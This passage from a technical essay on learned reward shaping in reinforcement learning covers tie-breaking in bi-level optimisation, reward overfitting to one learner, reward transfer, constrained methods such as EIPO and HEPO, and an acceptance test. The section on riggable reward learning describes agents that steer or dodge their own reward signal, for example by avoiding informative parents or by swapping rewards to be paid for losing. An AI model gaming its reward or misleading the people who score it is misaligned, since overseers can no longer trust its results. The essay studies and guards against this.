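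Suppose action A is worth 1, action B is worth 0, and 99% of the recorded actions are A. A learned score that is exact for A but gives B 1.5 has an average error of 0.015, yet it ranks B first. Fluri and colleagues prove that a low enough expected error rules out a bad result. In this example the error must be below 0.01, and that threshold falls as B becomes rarer in the data.

If training stops far from the inner optimum, the score partly reflects how the policy behaved before the latest change to the shaping. With z = 1, no entropy bonus and a step size of 1, a policy that starts at p = 0.9 still has a true return of 0.84 after five updates. The return drops below 0.5 after 14 updates and then approaches 0. A designer who trains longer with this shaping gets a much worse agent than the one the outer loop scored. Stopping early is harmless if the designer deploys the scored policy itself.

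When no setting of φ leads to a good policy, even the best φ the outer loop can find will produce a poor one. This failure is easier to detect than the others because the true return stays low. Giving each state-action pair its own shaping reward usually prevents it, provided the policy network can represent the right behaviour, because a large enough bonus can make any action the best one.

Scoring episodes that don't represent real use hide failures. Suppose slippery floors appear in 1% of the scoring episodes but 30% of real use. A robot that always falls on them loses one percentage point from its measured success rate, but 30 points from its success rate in real use.

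### Ties between inner optima

At z = 0.5, actions A and B both have a shaped reward of 1. Every policy is then an inner optimum, and the true return can be anything from 0 to 1. *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026) describes a bi-level problem with such ties as not well posed until someone adds a rule for breaking them. The common rules give different answers:

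| Rule for the tie at z = 0.5 | True return |
|---|---|
| Optimistic: the inner optimum with the best outer score | 1 |
| Pessimistic: the inner optimum with the worst outer score | 0 |
| Limit of a vanishing entropy bonus | 0.5 |
| Exact policy gradient without an entropy bonus | Same as at the start of training |

The optimistic rule is risky when the shaping reward is learned freely. The outer loop could choose F = −r, which cancels the true reward everywhere. All policies would then tie at a shaped return of zero, so a new agent trained on the shaped reward would learn nothing. The optimistic rule would still score this shaping by the best true return available, while the pessimistic rule would score it by the worst.

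Pessimism takes more computation. According to *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025), it effectively adds a third level, because the program must track the worst policy among the inner optima. The problem also needs stronger assumptions to have a solution. Suppose the outer score is p + 0.1z, which rises slightly with the bonus z. The pessimistic score rises towards 1.05 as z approaches 0.5 from below, then drops to 0.05 at z = 0.5, so no z is best. Banihashem and colleagues avoid such cases with a safety margin that keeps the shaping some distance from the tie.

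*Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) directly handles inner problems with many solutions. It replaces the pessimistic score with a smooth approximation and optimises it in a single loop, using only first derivatives. In tests on spam filtering, where senders adapt to the filter, the pessimistic version had advantages over the optimistic one. The theory requires a convex inner problem. The two-action example meets this requirement if the policy parameter is p itself, because the shaped return is then linear in p, but policies for longer tasks generally don't.

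Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Select-then-differentiate*, use the optimistic formulation. They allow the inner solutions to form a continuous surface, as the solutions of large neural networks often do, and prove that the outer score still has a gradient if only one point on the surface has the best outer score. Their method samples many near-optimal inner solutions, picks the one with the best outer score and differentiates there. If the surface has k dimensions, halving the main selection error takes about 2ᵏ times as many samples, or 1,024 times for k = 10.

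Masiha and colleagues tested a variant that needs less computation on four language models, and it gave the best scores on two mathematics benchmarks for all four. The theorem requires the surface to have the same dimension for every φ, so it doesn't cover the tie in the two-action example. There, the inner optimum is a single policy on either side of z = 0.5 but an interval of policies at the tie. An optimistic method also has to return the policy it selected, since a new training run could end at a different inner optimum.

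Ordinary alternating training follows neither rule. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, show that the result can depend on every setting of the outer parameters along the way. In one experiment, the outer loop learned a few artificial images so that a classifier trained on them alone would recognise real handwritten digits. In another, it learned how to distort the training images. The accuracies on real images were:

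| Inner training | One artificial image | Ten artificial images | Learned distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the classifier at every outer step | 30.7% | 89.1% | 84.9% |
| Continue with the same classifier | 90.8% | 97.5% | 92.8% |
| Continue, then retrain on the final outer parameters | 12.9% | 17.1% | 9.2% |

The single image changed throughout training, and the classifier retained something from each version. The final image contained almost none of this information, so a new classifier trained on it did little better than chance.

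Vicol and colleagues studied classifiers, but a policy in an alternating run can retain the effects of earlier shaping in the same way. If a policy reaches p = 0.9 under good shaping and z then moves to 0.5, the policy stays at p = 0.9, while a new policy that starts at p = 0.5 stays there. If the inner problem has a unique optimum and training reaches it, the resulting policy does not depend on earlier shaping.

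### When the policy can influence its reward

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that maximise a reward while still learning what it is. Its example is a child who asks a parent which career to choose. Becoming a banker earns 10 if "banker" is the right answer, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if "doctor" is right. The answer from whichever parent the child asks determines which career is right.

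They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. For a history h of actions and observations, the probability of a reward function R must have the form

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The history matters only as evidence about μ. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

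A process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the reward by choosing whom to ask. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent can swap the two reward functions before the toss. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because it is then rewarded for losing, which is easier than winning.

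Riggable processes can make an agent act against every goal it might have. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her and gets 9 instead of 1, although asking the father would have been better under either function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to such behaviour after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

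They also trained agents by Q-learning in a small grid with both parents, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them and went straight for the money. It still counted each career as equally likely to be right because it had not asked, so its expected reward was 4.9. Judged by the answer the parents would have given, its reward was −0.1. The paper's remedy is to use the reward the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. An agent with this reward fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

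The paper doesn't discuss bi-level shaping, but its definitions help to identify the exposed designs. In any alternating run, the policy's episodes influence the next φ, so the learned reward depends on the policy. This becomes dangerous when the policy gains from that influence:

| Design | Does training favour steering the reward? |
|---|---|
| Policy and shaping both maximise the shaped return | Yes, a more generous reward counts as progress |
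| The agent maximises its shaped return across many changes of φ | Yes, behaviour that leads to generous shaping pays off |
| People's judgements of the policy's own episodes set the outer score | Yes, if misleading behaviour improves the score |
| φ stays fixed during each policy update, and a fixed program computes the true reward | No, unless the agent can tamper with that program or its records |

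LIRPG, BiPaRS and BARFI belong in the last row when a simulator supplies the true reward. PARL is more exposed to rigging, because its outer gradient is designed to account for how the policy changes the episodes that people compare. A designer who adjusts the reward by hand during training also makes rigging possible. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

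### Rewards that suit only one learner

An outer loop tunes the shaping for one learning algorithm with one set of hyperparameters, and another learner may do badly with that shaping. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured the size of this effect in a version of the hunger-and-thirst world that Singh, Lewis and Barto used. The true return was the number of time steps without hunger. Each candidate reward was a set of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They had 5,196 candidates after removing those that obviously rewarded the wrong behaviour.

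They trained ten Q-learning agents on each candidate reward for 2,000 episodes and ranked the candidates by the true return over all of training. Then they changed one hyperparameter and ranked them again. Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, which means that two randomly chosen rewards keep their order only about 54% of the time.

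Some of this disagreement may be noise, since ten runs can't rank thousands of rewards precisely. The pairs that Booth and colleagues repeated are stronger evidence. Across 1,000 further runs, one reward averaged about 94,000 of 400,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

They also ranked 107 rewards under each of four algorithms. Five of the six pairs of rankings had correlations between −0.08 and 0.13, and the rankings for PPO and A2C were somewhat more similar, with a correlation of 0.25. The true reward ranked first for both PPO and A2C. One reward gave 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN, a deep version of Q-learning, but only 107 with A2C. Over 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so chance had exaggerated the initial difference, but it was still large.

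People overfit rewards too. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and hyperparameters. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms.

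The layout of the grid also mattered. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards had the right optimal policy, but only 14 did when the corners were opposite. An outer loop that scored policies only with adjacent corners would have accepted at least 11 rewards that fail with opposite ones. Many participants had rated how good each state was without considering how rewards add up over time, and one such reward made it optimal to stand at the water and drink forever.

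These results all come from one small world, and the candidate rewards came from a grid or from people rather than being learned by a gradient method. They still suggest that the designer should measure the true return again if either the learned reward or its training settings change.

### Reusing a learned reward

A reward that has to work for many learners can transfer better. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) extended LIRPG from one training run to many. Each run, called a lifetime, starts with a new random policy and a new task from the same family. The agent trains on the learned reward alone, and the outer score is the true return over the whole lifetime. The method differentiates through only a few policy updates and uses a learned value function to estimate the rest of the return.

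The reward network receives the whole history of the lifetime, so its rewards can depend on what the agent has already tried. In one grid world, object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with new values in every lifetime. The learned reward led agents to A and C in the first episodes, and then to whichever had proved better. It steered them away from B throughout. In another version, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. The learned reward turned negative shortly before each swap, which made the policy more random and helped it adapt.

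Zheng and colleagues then gave the learned reward to different agents. The reward still worked when they swapped left with right and up with down, and when they added four diagonal moves. It also helped Q-learning agents, although it had been trained only with actor-critic agents. Two methods that transfer a policy instead of a reward did poorly with the swapped actions. With the original actions, one of them, RL², learned faster than the agents with the learned reward, because its policy could already move around.

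The reward transferred to new actions because it depends on how the state changes, not on which action caused the change. The results of Skalse and colleagues imply that this transfer is risky. Training determines the reward only for state changes that occur during training, and these included no diagonal moves. The network had to generalise to assign rewards to diagonal moves, which worked here but is not guaranteed to work.

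This transfer between algorithms is compatible with the results of Booth and colleagues, who compared thousands of rewards with each other, whereas Zheng and colleagues tested whether one reward helps another learner. Zheng and colleagues also trained their reward across many starting policies and tasks, which makes it harder to overfit to one of them. The quadcopter weights that MORSE learned, described earlier, are newer evidence that shaping can carry over to harder conditions. All of these tests were close to the original task, so none shows that a learned reward is safe in a substantially different environment.

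### Requiring the policy to match an unshaped one

Instead of relying on the outer loop to find harmless shaping, a designer can add a requirement on the trained policy. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, do this for exploration bonuses. Their method, EIPO, solves

maximise J̃(π) subject to J(π) = the best true return of any policy

Nobody knows the best true return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the true reward alone and uses it as a reference. A multiplier α, which can't be negative, enforces the requirement. The shaped policy trains on

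(1 + α) r + F

and α changes in proportion to the difference between the two true returns:

α ← α + β [ J(reference) − J(shaped policy) ]

In the two-action example with z = 1, the training reward is 1 + α for A and 2 for B. At α = 0 the shaped policy chooses B and earns a lower return than the reference policy, so α rises. Once α passes 1, the agent chooses A. Dividing the training reward by 1 + α gives r + F/(1 + α), which has the same optimal policies. The multiplier therefore acts as an outer loop that adjusts a single weight on F by comparing two returns instead of computing a hypergradient. It can shrink a harmful bonus but can't reverse its sign.

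Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game and a bonus for unfamiliar screens. They measured how often a run with each method beat a run of PPO trained on the true reward alone, averaged over the games. The plain bonus won 49% of the time, no better than chance, while EIPO won 65% of the time (confidence interval 62% to 67%). Against a bonus that fades out on a fixed schedule, EIPO won 59% of the time. It did about as well as the plain bonus on the games where that bonus helps. EIPO's advantage was less consistent with a second type of bonus. Chen and colleagues suggest using EIPO for other kinds of shaping but don't test this.

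The reference policy determines how much protection the constraint gives. If the true reward is so sparse that the reference policy never earns any, every shaped policy satisfies the constraint. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) instead uses a policy trained only on the heuristic reward as the reference. Its method, HEPO, requires the new policy to earn at least as much true return as that one. On 29 simulated robot tasks, HEPO used the benchmarks' carefully designed heuristics better than ordinary PPO did. It also coped with poorer heuristics written by non-experts.

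In the two-action example, however, an agent that trains only on the misleading bonus has a true return of 0, so HEPO's constraint rules out nothing. EIPO is safer when the agent can learn something from the true reward alone, and HEPO is more useful when the heuristic is good but incomplete.

Lee and colleagues also object to relying on guarantees like those of potential-based shaping, because methods that have them often did worse in their tests than training on the heuristic alone. A constraint on the true return addresses performance directly, but it depends on noisy estimates of the returns of two policies that are still learning. A designer can add this constraint to a bi-level method by accepting a new φ only if the resulting policy earns at least as much true return as the reference policy on separate episodes.

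### An acceptance test

Before relying on a learned shaping reward, a designer can carry out four checks.

The designer should score the policy on held-out episodes, starting states or environments that neither loop has used, and should look at the result only once. The validation scores that guide GERS and DERL can't serve as this test, because a score used to select a candidate tends to overstate how well that candidate performs. The held-out set should include the hardest conditions the agent will meet and enough episodes to reveal rare failures. If 300 representative episodes contain no serious failure, the true rate of serious failure is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

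The designer freezes φ and trains new policies on it from scratch, as in the earlier baseline comparison, but at least one set of runs uses a different algorithm or discount factor. If the new policies do much worse than the first one even with the original settings, the first policy probably did well because of earlier versions of the shaping. That policy may still be usable, but the final reward is not. If the new policies fail only with the new settings, the reward suits only the original learner and should be used only with it.

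The designer can remove the shaping late in training, for example by lowering the weight on F to zero over the last tenth and continuing on the true reward alone. A rise in the true return means that the shaping was holding the policy back. A steady return is only weak evidence that the shaping was harmless, because a policy that has stopped exploring may not respond. A fall may only mean that the critic hasn't adjusted to the new reward, so the designer should retrain the critic before drawing conclusions.

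**The designer should inspect where the learned reward is largest.** Raw values can mislead, because a potential term can make the reward large in some states without affecting the optimal policy. It is better to compare F between the actions in one state, then watch recordings of those with the highest F. The designer should also sort episodes by shaped return and look for those that rank high but have a low true return. The designer can also search for loops with a positive total shaped reward, like those that kept the simulated bicycle riding in circles.
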